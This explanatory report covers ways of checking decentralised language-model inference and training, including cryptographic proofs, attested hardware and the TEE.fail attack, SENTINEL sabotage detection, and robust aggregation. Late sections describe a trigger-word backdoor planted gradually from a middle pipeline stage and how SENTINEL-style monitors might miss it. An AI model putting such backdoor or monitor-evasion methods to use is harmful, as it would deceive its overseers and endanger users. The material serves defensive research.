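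But this doesn't catch a node whose error is within the tolerance. The node's output looks like an honest result from a different card, and so do the outputs of all the later nodes. Zamir's proof is about this kind of check. Comparing the last activations with those from a correct run of the whole chain can reveal that the error has grown, but not where it started. A verifier that uses both checks may therefore find that the answer is clearly wrong even though every node passes.

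Running each stage on its real input also loses much of the advantage of a fingerprint, because the verifier needs the full activations that passed between the nodes. The sender and receiver both have to sign these activations, or they could disagree about what was sent. Anyone who stores the activations may be able to recover the prompt.

A smaller tolerance leaves an attacker less room. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) recommends at least four bytes per number for checking inference, because higher precision reduces the differences between honest runs. It adds that an attacker would struggle to find a harmful change fast enough to answer a client in real time, but doesn't treat this as a guarantee. Matching hardware also helps. Karvonen and colleagues could detect even their smallest changes to the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 when the verifier used the same cards and software as the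 node.

Some systems try to remove the tolerance. *EigenAI* (2026) controls the hardware and software so that honest runs match exactly. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports that a verifier can predict every bit of the output from ordinary inference software on four types of Nvidia card. The verifier must know the hardware, the software versions, how the model is divided among cards and how many requests the node was processing together. The number of requests changes constantly, so a node would have to record it while working.

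## Cryptographic proofs and attested hardware

Most ways of checking a node's work need a verifier that can run the promised model, and most accept some numerical error. A succinct proof avoids both limitations. The node sends the proof as a file with its answer, and the client can check it on an ordinary processor. A valid proof shows that the model with a particular published fingerprint produces exactly this output from this input. With attested hardware, the node instead runs the model inside a chip designed to stop even the machine's owner from reading or altering the work.

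### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

A verifier can check a large calculation with a much smaller one if it makes random choices that the node cannot predict. Freivalds' check does this for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in a language model. Suppose that matrix *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), that *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and that a node reports their product *C* as (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks two random numbers, say 2 and 5:

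1. Combining the rows of *A* gives 2 × (1, 2) + 5 × (3, 4) = (17, 24).
2. Multiplying this by *B* gives 17 × (5, 6) + 24 × (7, 8) = (253, 294).
3. Combining the rows of *C* gives 2 × (19, 22) + 5 × (43, 50) = (253, 294), so the product passes.

If the node had reported 51 instead of 50, the last step would have given (253, 299). Proof systems use arithmetic in which each random number has *p* possible values, so a false product has at most a 1/*p* chance of passing. The check doesn't reduce the work for matrices this small, but for two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices it takes about 50 million multiplications instead of 69 billion.

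When a model writes one token at a time, it mostly multiplies a matrix of weights by a single list of numbers. Freivalds' check saves no work here, because combining the rows of the matrix takes as much computation as the multiplication itself. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem for models with public weights by having the client compare only a few randomly chosen numbers. Such a small sample would usually miss a single wrong number, so the client first applies an error-correcting code, which spreads any error over many positions. Anyone can prepare the matching coded version of the weights in advance.

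The node does almost no extra work. In tests, a laptop and a desktop received 7 to 33 verified tokens per second from a 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, a model neither could run on its own. But the client repeats the other steps of each layer, so the node must send it the result of every matrix multiplication. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, this comes to roughly 19 MB per token before compression, compared with 80 KB for a 70-billion-parameter model on a four-node Petals chain. Merbaum and colleagues used a 1-gigabit-per-second connection, which many homes do not have.

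### From one product to a whole model

A succinct proof needs much less data. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system whose proofs for a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 35 KB per token.

A proof requires exact arithmetic, so the node has to run a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, with weights rounded to eight bits. The proof's calculations take place in a finite field, which means that numbers wrap around at a prime, in this case 2,130,706,433. A node could cheat by changing a total by exactly that amount, because the equations would still hold. Sable prevents this by keeping every total below the prime. The largest sums in a linear layer add up 32,768 products of eight-bit numbers and reach about a quarter of the prime.

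The node commits to the weights and to its intermediate results before it learns any of the random choices. It then uses a method called sum-check to prove each matrix product. Take the 50 in the example, which is 3 × 6 + 4 × 8. Number the two terms *k* = 0 and *k* = 1. The first factor, 3 and then 4, follows the line 3 + *k*, and the second, 6 and then 8, follows 6 + 2*k*. Both terms are therefore values of

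*g*(*k*) = (3 + *k*)(6 + 2*k*) = 18 + 12*k* + 2*k*².

The node sends the coefficients 18, 12 and 2. The verifier confirms that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 18 + 32 = 50, then picks a random value of *k*, say 10. At *k* = 10 the node's formula gives 338, and the committed factors give 13 × 26 = 338, so the claim passes. To claim 51, the node would have to send a false formula, such as 18 + 13*k* + 2*k*², which gives 348 instead of 338. Two different quadratic formulas agree at two points at most, so a false claim has about one chance in a billion of passing.

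A sum of 4,096 terms takes 12 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms. Sable draws its random numbers from a much larger set than the example does, which makes an undetected error far less likely. The verifier still has to know that the two factors at the random point are correct. One comes from the committed weights, and the other comes from the output of an earlier step. That output becomes the next claim to prove, and the process repeats backwards through the model to the prompt.

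The softmax step in attention uses exponentials, which sum-check cannot handle directly. Sable has a fixed table of rounded exponentials, and the node proves that every value it used is in the table. Suppose it used entry 5 twice and entry 7 once. For a random number *Z*,

1/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 7) = 2/(*Z* − 5) + 1/(*Z* − 7).

The left side has one fraction for each value used, and the right side has one for each table entry, multiplied by the number of times that entry was used. If the node had used 6 and the table had no 6, the left side would contain 1/(*Z* − 6), and no choice of counts on the right could match it. A passage of 16,384 tokens needs about 700 billion of these lookups. Sable splits them into batches because a false value used exactly 2,130,706,433 times would cancel out.

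The node computes the random numbers itself from a hash of everything it has committed to so far, so it does not have to wait for a verifier to send them. The hash leaves it almost no room to pick numbers that would help it cheat. Because the final proof is exact, it also rules out the tiny errors that can pass approximate layer-by-layer checks and then grow.

### What proofs cost in 2026

In 2024, zkLLM could prove one pass through a model with up to 13 billion parameters in less than 15 minutes, according to Solberg. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) write in *DeepProve* that zkLLM covered only some components of the model, and that their own system is the first to prove every token of an answer efficiently. Their system proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and a client can check the proof in 1 to 3.7 seconds. Distributing the work over several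 machines raises the speed to 1,855 tokens per minute.

That is still only 31 tokens per second. NVIDIA reports generating more than 1,000 tokens per second for a single user with the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 on eight of its Blackwell cards. GPT-2 is also so small that nobody needs a swarm to run it.

FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, works on the same Llama 4 model, a mixture-of-experts design that uses about 17 billion parameters for each token. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve takes about a minute.

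| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Time to check a proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve | GPT-2 | 2.9 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | 1.4 | 1 to 3.7 seconds |
| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion parameters | 17 for one request, 111 for a batch of 24 | 17 to 21 seconds |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 44 | 19 seconds |

The FlashProve speeds in Razzaq (2026), *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, are easy to misread because they count all the tokens the model processes, including the prompt. Solberg points out that, by default, each proof confirms only one new token, the most probable one after the given text. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including any random choice of tokens and where the reply ends.

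Two other systems are harder to compare. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) divides a model into reusable operations with a proof for each, and reports smaller proofs and faster checks than earlier systems. The company Attestable announced 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. However, noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable had not named its proof system by August 2026, so outsiders could not assess its security.

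With Sable, proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as ordinary inference. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 to 94 times the usual graphics-card time, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. Solberg puts the price of proving a 4,096-token request at 6.4 US cents, or about $16 per million tokens. That is roughly 280 times what BeeNet would pay a card's owner for a million output tokens, although the models may differ.

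A network could require proofs for only a few answers, chosen at random after delivery. If proving an answer takes 50 times as much computation as producing it, proving 2% of answers doubles the total computation. Rerunning the model to check an answer takes far less, so proofs make sense mainly when nobody the client trusts can run the model, or when the client does not want to show the prompt to additional verifiers.

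The whole-number version of the model is also slightly worse. With Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's most probable token matched the ordinary model's at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity was 8.3% higher. But for two Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge test and a mathematics test stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the ordinary versions' scores.

Few volunteers could produce these proofs at home. FlashProve needs an 80 GB GPU and about 290 GB of RAM, and Sable needs up to 188 GB of RAM. In principle, each node in a chain could prove only its own stage, using commitments to the activations that enter and leave it. A missing or invalid proof would then identify the node at fault.

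### Proving only a sample of the work

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) avoids the whole-number version by letting the provider run its ordinary software and later prove a random sample of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. A proof for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 took 450 seconds to generate on a graphics card and 10 milliseconds to check.

The guarantee is much weaker, because at the default settings a provider can skip just under half of the work, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass every time. Lowering this limit to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and multiplies the proving work by about 6.6. Song accepts the higher limit because the system targets providers who substitute a cheaper model, which makes most of the computation wrong. The system would do little against someone who runs the right model and then changes one word of the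 output.

### What stays hidden, and from whom

Many of these are zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. FlashProve uses this property to hide the weights from the client. That matters to companies with private models, but a swarm usually runs a public one. A proof protects against false results but not against data leakage, because the node still receives either the prompt or activations from which the node's owner can recover the prompt.

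Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one contains fragments of the model's weights and activations, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to recover all the weights. For an open model, the activation fragments matter more. Solberg warns that combining different clients' requests in one proof would leak their prompts to each other.

*Maverick* has an optional mode that hides the prompt from the node. The client adds a random-looking mask to each list of numbers it sends and removes the mask's effect from the result. Every matrix multiplication then needs an exchange of messages. At four exchanges per layer, an 80-layer model would need 320 per token, which would take more than six seconds on a connection with a 20-millisecond round trip. The mode is therefore better suited to machines in the same data centre. Gupta and colleagues' protocol also combines privacy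 with checking, but it relies on two servers that do not collude.

### Proofs of training

Proving a training run is much harder, because the proof has to cover the backward pass and the weight update at every step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system, Kaizen, that took about 15 minutes to prove one step for VGG-11, a small image network. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take about 104 days. *VeriLoRA* (2025) restricts the problem to fine-tuning with small adapters.

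Liang and colleagues instead have the trainer prove the finished model's loss on test passages. The trainer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the passages, so it cannot tune the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Such a proof could show that a swarm had produced a competent model, but not that every node had trained honestly. A model with a backdoor could pass unless the auditor happened to include the trigger in the test passages.

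### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep its contents safe even from someone who controls the rest of the machine. Used for inference, it works like this:

1. The processor encrypts the memory that the protected program uses, so the owner and the operating system cannot read it.
2. The processor computes a hash of the program and signs a report containing it, using a secret attestation key that the chip's maker vouches for.
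3. The client checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects.
4. The client encrypts the prompt so that only the protected program can read it.

Nvidia's H100 and some later data-centre cards have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the graphics card. If the hardware works as intended, a TEE addresses both leakage and false results, because the owner can neither see the prompt nor alter the computation. It also runs the ordinary model without converting it to whole numbers. Merbaum and colleagues consider its performance practical, unlike that of cryptographic methods, but warn that its security guarantees may not always hold.

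Companies already use attestation in their own data centres. noze describes Google's Private AI Compute, which gives a machine its credentials only after checking its attestation. A swarm has a narrower choice of hardware because the method works only with specific graphics cards, as Song points out. Most gaming cards that volunteers own are not among them.

### When the suspect owns the machine

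In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published *TEE.fail*, an attack on the TEEs in current Intel and AMD server processors. SecurityWeek explains that the attacker places a device between the processor and its memory to record the encrypted traffic. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers used these repetitions to extract secret keys. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the device costs less than $1,000 and that the attack recovered attestation keys even from fully updated machines. Two attacks on older memory, WireTap and Battering RAM, were published a few weeks earlier.

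A stolen attestation key is worse than a single leaked prompt because its holder can sign a false report that a program is running in a protected environment. The researchers used this method to bypass Nvidia's confidential mode and run AI software without protection. The client would see a report with a valid signature, send the prompt and have no sign that the machine's owner could read it.

The chipmakers do not promise protection against such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix because physical attacks are out of scope. SC Media reports that Intel plans no fix either. Nvidia's description of the H100's confidential mode, quoted by noze, excludes "sophisticated physical attacks".

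This exclusion is easier to accept in a data centre, where an attacker has to get past guards and cameras and the operator has a business to lose. In a swarm, a potential attacker has the machine at home and can take their time opening it. The attack takes skill, but one stolen key might be used to produce many false reports. A network could limit this by refusing to accept the same key from several nodes, though that would not protect clients of the first node to use it. In a chain of nodes, one machine with broken protection may be enough to expose the prompt.

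### What each method asks the client to trust

| | Succinct proof | Attested hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The client must trust | The cryptography, the checking software and the published fingerprint of the weights | The chip's maker, its firmware and the owner's inability to tamper with the machine |
| Protection against false results | Yes, whoever owns the machine | Yes, while the hardware is secure |
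| Prompt hidden from the node's owner | No | Yes, while the hardware is secure |
| Main cost | 41 to 94 times the ordinary computation in the two largest tests | Special hardware |

The client also has to know what a proof covers. Solberg stresses that the node must never supply the fingerprint of the weights, because it could then prove that the wrong model ran correctly. The client must also see the full text the model processed. Otherwise, a node could add hidden instructions and produce a valid proof for the altered prompt.

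The checking software may also contain errors. FlashProve's developers wrote machine-checked proofs of its protocol, but Pogorelec notes that the developers do not promise that the proofs exactly match the paper and the running code. Anyone can inspect the code and fix such an error for every client at once, but a hardware weakness like the one behind *TEE.fail* remains in the machines people already own.

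## Sabotage of one stage in pipeline training, and how it is detected

Cryptographic proofs are far too slow for a training run with thousands of steps, so pipeline training needs a faster way to detect nodes that send false activations or activation gradients.

These errors also last longer than errors during inference. A client who gets a bad answer can ask again, but in training a false signal immediately makes other nodes update their weights incorrectly, and the next batch of text is processed with those weights.

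### Why the stages cannot simply compare notes

When nodes train full copies of a model, they can compare their weight gradients before using any of them, and robust averaging reduces the influence of outliers. Lu and colleagues give two reasons why this does not work in a pipeline. First, many organisers have the resources for only one chain of nodes, so each batch produces a single activation at each stage, with nothing to compare it to. Second, each stage depends entirely on the one before it. An honest node that receives a list of zeros cannot detect whether someone tampered with them, and can only process them and pass on the result.

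SWARM has several nodes at each stage, but they process different text, so even honest nodes produce different activations. Activations also vary more with the text than weight gradients do, which makes it harder to define a normal activation.

Detection may flag an honest node instead of the attacker, because the error can grow as it passes through later stages. Suppose a system flags any node whose activations deviate from normal by 0.06 more than usual. An attacker at stage 5 adds an extra deviation of 0.02, and each later stage doubles it. The extra deviation reaches 0.04 at stage 6 and 0.08 at stage 7, so the system flags the honest node at stage 7.

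### The first attacks, and a defence that repeats the work

Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, credit Lu and colleagues with the first attack on pipeline training. In this deliberately crude attack, the malicious stage reversed the sign of its activations in the forward pass and replaced the activation gradient with random noise in the backward pass. The attacker tampers with each step with a set probability, called the attack rate, according to *Exploring the Robustness of Decentralized Training for Large Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of Lu and colleagues' work.

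Lu and colleagues fine-tuned language models split across six machines. The table gives the perplexity of a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 afterwards, where lower is better.

| Training text | No attack | False activations, 30% of steps | False activations, 70% | False gradients, 30% | False gradients, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | 40 | 56 | 2,504 | 25 | 788 |
| Abstracts of research papers | 35 | 29 | 843 | 23 | 275 |
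| Web pages | 53 | 989 | 3,226 | 105 | 2,065 |

Tampering with 70% of steps made the model useless. At 30%, the results were erratic. Across this model and a second, smaller one, the attacked version had lower perplexity than the clean one in 7 of 12 tests. Lu and colleagues suspect that the clean models had trained for too long and overfitted. If so, these tests don't reliably measure the harm from occasional tampering.

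Their defence makes every node check its predecessor:

1. Each node stores the previous stage's layers as well as its own.
2. When a node sends its output, it also sends the input it used.
3. The next node runs its copy of the layers on that input and compares the result with the output it received.
4. The node two stages back sends its own output directly to the checking node, so an attacker cannot invent an input to match a false output.

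An alarm does not show which stage is at fault. If stage 7 reports an error, stage 5 or stage 6 may have sent false data, or the report itself may be false. Lu and colleagues add a trusted central server that relays all the data, which narrows the possibilities to stages 6 and 7. The server then skips both for that batch and connects stage 5 directly to stage 8. In a chain of six equal stages, skipping two leaves out a third of the model, but training still worked. A 7-billion-parameter BLOOM model trained on paper abstracts reached a perplexity of 28 with the defence and 818 without it. The run without an attack reached 59, worse than the defended run, possibly because skipping layers reduces overfitting.

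Lu and colleagues say the check detects every attack. They support this with a logical argument but did not test the detector separately. The argument assumes a single malicious stage. If two neighbouring stages colluded, the second could choose not to raise the alarm. The argument also ignores rounding. The experiments used four types of graphics card, which can round differently, so a real system would need to tolerate small mismatches.

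The main drawback is that every node has to run two stages' layers, store both sets of weights and keep the copy up to date as training changes the original. Lu and colleagues did not measure this overhead. Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that duplicating the work would halve the speed of a swarm, from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483.

### SENTINEL: comparing each signal with recent ones

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to detect sabotage without recomputing any node's work. Trusted verifiers between the stages receive everything that passes and look for signals that differ from recent ones.

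Each verifier keeps a moving average *m* for its stage. If *a*ₜ is the average of the activations that the stage's nodes sent at step *t*, the verifier computes

*m*ₜ = β*m*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − β)*a*ₜ.

With β = 0.9, a moving average of 2.0 rises to 2.1 when the latest value is 3.0. A second moving average, with β = 0.8, covers the activation gradients.

The verifier then measures how far each node's signal is from the moving average in four ways:

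- the mean absolute difference between corresponding numbers;
- the squared difference after rescaling both lists to the same average and spread;
- the share of numbers with the opposite sign;
- the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares how the values are distributed along random directions.

Different attacks show up on different measures. Suppose the moving average is (2, −1, 1, −2). A node that doubles every number sends (4, −2, 2, −4). No signs change, and rescaling removes the difference completely, but the mean absolute difference is 1.5. In a test with mixed attacks, the mean absolute difference was the best single measure, with an F1 score of 79%, compared with 88% for all four measures together. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged nodes that are malicious, with recall, the share of malicious nodes that the system flags.

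The verifier sets the threshold from the quartiles of recent honest deviations. Suppose a quarter of them are below 0.10, half are below 0.12 and three quarters are below 0.14. The middle half then spans 0.04. The verifier multiplies this span by *k*, initially 1.5 in most of the activation tests, and flags any deviation that differs from the median by 1.5 × 0.04 = 0.06 or more. A signal therefore passes only if its deviation is between 0.06 and 0.18. The lower limit catches a lazy node that sends back the moving average, because its deviation is zero.

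If deviations from honest nodes followed a bell curve, *k* = 1.5 would flag about 4% of them. A node that sends a signal at every step would soon collect several false flags. The verifier therefore adjusts *k* continually to hold false alarms near a target, such as 1%, over the last 100 steps. It bans a node after five violations but cancels one violation after 100 clean steps. It bans a node immediately for a deviation about 100 times the threshold.

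When a SENTINEL verifier flags a node's activations, it also warns the verifiers at later stages that the batch is tainted, so they do not count inherited errors against their own nodes or include them in their moving averages. During the backward pass, the verifiers replace the batch's gradients with the moving average of earlier gradients, which keeps the errors from reaching the weights. If a verifier flags a gradient instead, it warns the verifiers at earlier stages.

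This rule works only if the first verifier detects the attack. In the example with stages 5 to 7, the deviation at stage 5 was too small to flag, so SENTINEL would not treat the batch as tainted and would still flag the honest node at stage 7.

If a verifier flags more than half of the nodes at a stage, it assumes that the text or the model has changed naturally and clears the flags. This rule would also protect attackers who control most of a stage.

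### Which attacks it catches

The main tests trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model from scratch for 5,000 steps, with 16 stages of eight nodes each. At each stage open to attack, two of the eight nodes were malicious, and about a quarter of the attackers acted at the same time. The table shows some results on one collection of web text. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82.

| Attack | F1 | Loss with SENTINEL | Loss without it |
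|---|---|---|---|
| Activations replaced with zeros | 100% | 3.81 | 11.76 |
| Activations from 100 steps earlier | 94% | 3.84 | 7.68 |
| Noise added to activations | 88% | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| Gradients replaced with random numbers | 100% | 3.82 | 9.60 |
| All gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| 1% of gradient signs reversed | 0% | 3.99 | 3.98 |

F1 was above 90% for 16 of the 24 attacks in this test. SENTINEL missed every attack that reversed the signs of gradients. This is probably because gradients from different texts largely cancel out, so their moving average is close to zero and a reversed gradient is no further from it than a correct one.

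The missed attacks left the loss at 3.99 instead of 3.82, which makes perplexity about 19% higher. Dolatabadi and colleagues stress that the harm was small, which is true compared with a loss of 11.76. An organiser might attribute the higher perplexity to a poor choice of settings and never look for an attacker.

They also offer a proof that undetected attacks can shift the result of training only slightly, by an amount proportional to the threshold. The proof shows that every change below a certain size passes the check, but then wrongly infers that no larger change can pass. With the threshold of 0.06 and a quarter of the nodes malicious, the limit for the mean absolute difference would be 0.06 / 1.25 = 0.048. But if each moving average is 2.00 and an honest node would send 2.12, a malicious node could send 1.88 instead. Its deviation from the average would still be 0.12, although it had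 changed every number by 0.24, five times that limit. Another measure might catch this, but the proof does not establish that one will.

Harder tests produced lower scores:

- With mixed attacks and three malicious nodes out of eight at each open stage, F1 was between 87% and 90%.
- On a 1.2-billion-parameter model, SENTINEL missed every node that added noise to its activations. When nodes sent old activations, it caught all of them, but five of every eight nodes it flagged were honest.
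- On the largest model, with 4 billion parameters and 176 nodes, F1 was 80%. SENTINEL missed almost a third of the malicious nodes, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67.

The 176 nodes were simulated on eight graphics cards. A more realistic test used SWARM on 128 separate cloud machines, with a 0.6-billion-parameter model and 32 trainers acting as verifiers. Every node that SENTINEL flagged was malicious, but it missed a quarter of the attackers when they altered only gradients and a third when they also altered activations. Training with SENTINEL still proceeded normally, whereas the run without verification went badly wrong.

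An undetected attacker is more dangerous in SWARM because random routing eventually sends every trainer's data through the attacker's node. The false signals from that node can distort all the trainers' moving averages, and the trainers may then flag the honest nodes at that stage.

SENTINEL caught every attacker in a test where the attackers knew how it worked. The malicious nodes kept their own moving averages and sent signals that drifted from those averages in a chosen direction. Without verification, the loss rose to about 7.8. SENTINEL caught the attackers because the honest majority had more influence on the real average than they did.

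### Why spot checks may come too late

Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random spot checks because some attacks damage a model within a few steps. A verifier that rechecks 5% of steps takes 20 steps on average to catch a node that always cheats, and by then the false updates have reached other nodes' weights. SENTINEL instead examines every signal. It typically banned the most obvious activation attackers after six or seven steps, and even before a ban it could keep a flagged batch from affecting the weights.

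The organiser could repair the damage by reloading weights saved before the attack, but this would discard the work honest nodes had done since that save. An attacker with many Sybil identities could force the organiser to do this repeatedly. Spot checks may still be useful against subtle cheating that does harm slowly, especially since SENTINEL is weakest against it.

### What the organiser has to provide

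SENTINEL needs verifiers that the organiser controls. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that these are affordable because SWARM's trainers already relay every signal and run on ordinary processors. For a 4-billion-parameter model, they estimate that a trainer costs about 15 US cents an hour, compared with $1.21 for a machine with a suitable graphics card.

Their company, Pluralis Research, has since removed this relay from its training system, Agora. The company's *What is Agora?* describes a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026 that tested direct routing between nodes in place of centralised trainers. The remaining central service helps nodes find each other but never handles a batch, according to the company's *Training Architecture*. Nodes answer each batch with "accepted", "busy" or "dropped", which confirms that they are responding but not that their numbers are correct. SENTINEL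 would need to run somewhere else, perhaps on the nodes themselves, where the verifiers would no longer be trusted. Some kind of check is still needed, since Pluralis Research expects long runs to attract people who join to disrupt them (*Agora*).

The organiser also has to run the first stage and the last two. Otherwise, an attacker could change the training text or the correct answers, and the stages in between would process the false data as normal.

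The moving averages must also be computed from honest nodes at first. In the tests, only honest nodes took part in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps, because starting the checks sooner wrongly flagged too many of them. Dolatabadi and colleagues give the example of an organiser that trains a 40-layer model on 40 of its own nodes before admitting 280 from the public. The organiser must therefore have enough hardware to hold the whole model, and volunteers only make training faster.

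Honest nodes must be a majority at every stage, not just overall. Suppose 13 stages are open to strangers, each with eight nodes assigned at random. If 10% of all nodes are malicious, there is about a 6% chance that they make up at least half of the nodes in at least one stage. If 25% are malicious, the chance is 79%. The experiments avoided this problem by placing a fixed number of attackers at each stage.

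Dolatabadi and colleagues prove a formula for how many malicious nodes a swarm can tolerate under random assignment. For 16 stages of eight nodes and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing for a swarm the size of their main test. With 16 nodes at each stage, it allows 19 malicious nodes out of 256. The guarantee no longer holds if attackers can choose their stage, as they might when nodes are asked to move to stages that are short of capacity.

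### A backdoor planted from the middle of the chain

All the attacks described so far make the model worse, so an organiser has some chance of noticing them. Ersoy and colleagues, two of whom work at the company Gensyn, instead tried to add a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance.

The researchers fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on conversations about finance. Four nodes held four layers each, and the attacker controlled the second stage. That node never saw the text, the answers or the other nodes' current weights, but the attacker knew which public model the fine-tuning started from and which layers the node would hold.

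Before the shared run, the attacker privately trains a copy of the public model, changing only the layers that the attacker's node will hold. The copy learns to answer dangerous requests when the prompt contains a trigger word and to behave safely otherwise. During the shared run, the attacker gradually adds the resulting change to the node's weights. The node otherwise trains normally.

The backdoored model answered 94% of unsafe prompts when the trigger was present. A model fine-tuned without the attack answered 20%, because fine-tuning on finance had weakened its safety training. Without the trigger, the backdoored model behaved much like the clean one, and its loss on finance conversations was almost the same.

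Ersoy and colleagues tested one defence, a further round of safety training on the finished model, but the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of unsafe prompts. When they added the whole change at the start instead of gradually, the loss jumped, which made the attack easier to notice, and the later safety training erased the backdoor.

The experiment used one small model, one type of trigger and a single chain. If eight nodes shared a stage and averaged their weights, one attacker's change would shrink to an eighth of its size. The attacker could make the change larger to compensate, but that might make it easier to notice. Ersoy and colleagues left fine-tuning with small adapters to future work. They mention Petals as the kind of system at risk, but Petals nodes are supposed to keep their layers fixed, so a backdoor in one node would not spread to others.

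### Whether monitoring would notice

Dolatabadi and colleagues say that SENTINEL does not address backdoors. Ersoy and colleagues did not test any detection method, so nobody has measured how SENTINEL would perform against their attack.

The verifiers would probably struggle to detect this attack. If the trigger does not appear in the shared training text, they never see the behaviour it causes, only side effects on ordinary text, which the attacker keeps small. The attacker also made the changes slowly, over roughly the first third of a 750-step run, while with β = 0.9 a signal loses half its influence on the moving average in about seven steps. If the attacker runs the only node in a stage, the moving average would follow the attacker's own drift.

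SENTINEL would have a better chance of detecting the attack at a stage with several nodes, since the honest ones would keep the average stable. The attacker's activations might then differ persistently from that average, but the verifier would detect this only if the difference were larger than the normal variation between batches. The drifting attack that SENTINEL caught made changes large enough to ruin training, so it is weak evidence that SENTINEL would catch smaller ones.

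Gensyn's *Backdoor in the Middle* warns that verification based on how well the model learns may provide no security against such an attack. The nearly unchanged loss supports this for checks that watch only the loss, but a check on the weights could still detect the attack. A verifier that repeated the node's updates from the same starting weights would get different weights as soon as the attacker added the first part of the backdoor. The duplicated layers that Lu and colleagues proposed and the replay method in Verde could both make this comparison, but neither has been tested against this attack, and both require a lot of extra computation.

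Comparing the weights of nodes at the same stage would take less work, but it is difficult in a system like Agora, where each node updates its own weights and averages only 5% of them with its peers every five steps. Averaging all the weights takes 100 steps, and honest nodes' weights drift apart in the meantime. A check would have to tolerate these differences, so it might miss a backdoor added slowly enough.

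## False updates and poisoned completions in training by replicas

When nodes with full copies of a model, or of one stage, take a plain average of their updates, a single node can shift the result by any amount. If four honest nodes send changes of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for a weight, and a malicious node sends −50, the average is −9.2. The weight moves in the wrong direction, about nine times as far as it should. The median (the middle value) of the five updates would still be 1.0.

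### Replacing the average

Researchers have proposed many rules that resist outliers, a field known as robust aggregation. Most of these rules rely on a trusted server to collect the updates, according to Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*. Let *g*ᵢ be the update from node *i*, *n* the number of nodes and *f* the largest number that might be malicious. Three well-known rules are:

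- The coordinate-wise median takes the median for each weight *k* separately: *x*ₖ = median(*g*₁ₖ, …, *g*ₙₖ).
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, selects one node's whole update. It gives each update the score Σⱼ ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖², counting only the *n* − *f* − 2 other updates closest to it, and selects the update with the lowest score.
- Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues proposed in 2020, finds the *x* that satisfies Σᵢ (*g*ᵢ − *x*) · min(1, τ/‖*g*ᵢ − *x*‖) = 0. Each update pulls *x* towards itself, but with a strength of at most τ.

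In the example above, Krum with *f* = 1 adds up the two smallest squared distances for each update. An update of 1.0 scores 0.01 and the false one scores about 5,192, so Krum selects 1.0. Centred clipping with τ = 1 gives 0.75, because at that value the honest updates pull upwards by 0.25, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.25, which balances the attacker's downward pull, clipped to 1. Sending −50,000 instead of −50 would make no difference. A smaller τ moves the result closer to the median, and a larger τ moves it closer to the average.

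The median can discard useful information. If three honest nodes send (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the average is (1, 1, 1), but the median for every weight is 0, so the model learns nothing. This may be why the coordinate-wise median failed to train an image model in Gorbunov and colleagues' tests even without an attack.

### Small shifts and unusual data

*A Little Is Enough*, a 2019 paper by Baruch and colleagues, describes attackers who agree on a false update that stays within the normal variation between honest nodes. Suppose seven honest nodes send 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and four malicious nodes all send 0.7. The median falls from 1.0 to 0.7. Krum also selects 0.7, because the four malicious updates are identical. The plain average falls only to 0.89. Gorbunov and colleagues note that this attack does more harm to median-based and clipping rules than to plain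 averaging.

Deviations in honest nodes' updates mostly cancel out over many steps, while attackers can push in the same direction at every step. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily accurate result if it ignores which node sent which update. They therefore applied centred clipping to a running average of each node's gradients. Averaging reduces the honest noise, so attackers can deviate less without standing out.

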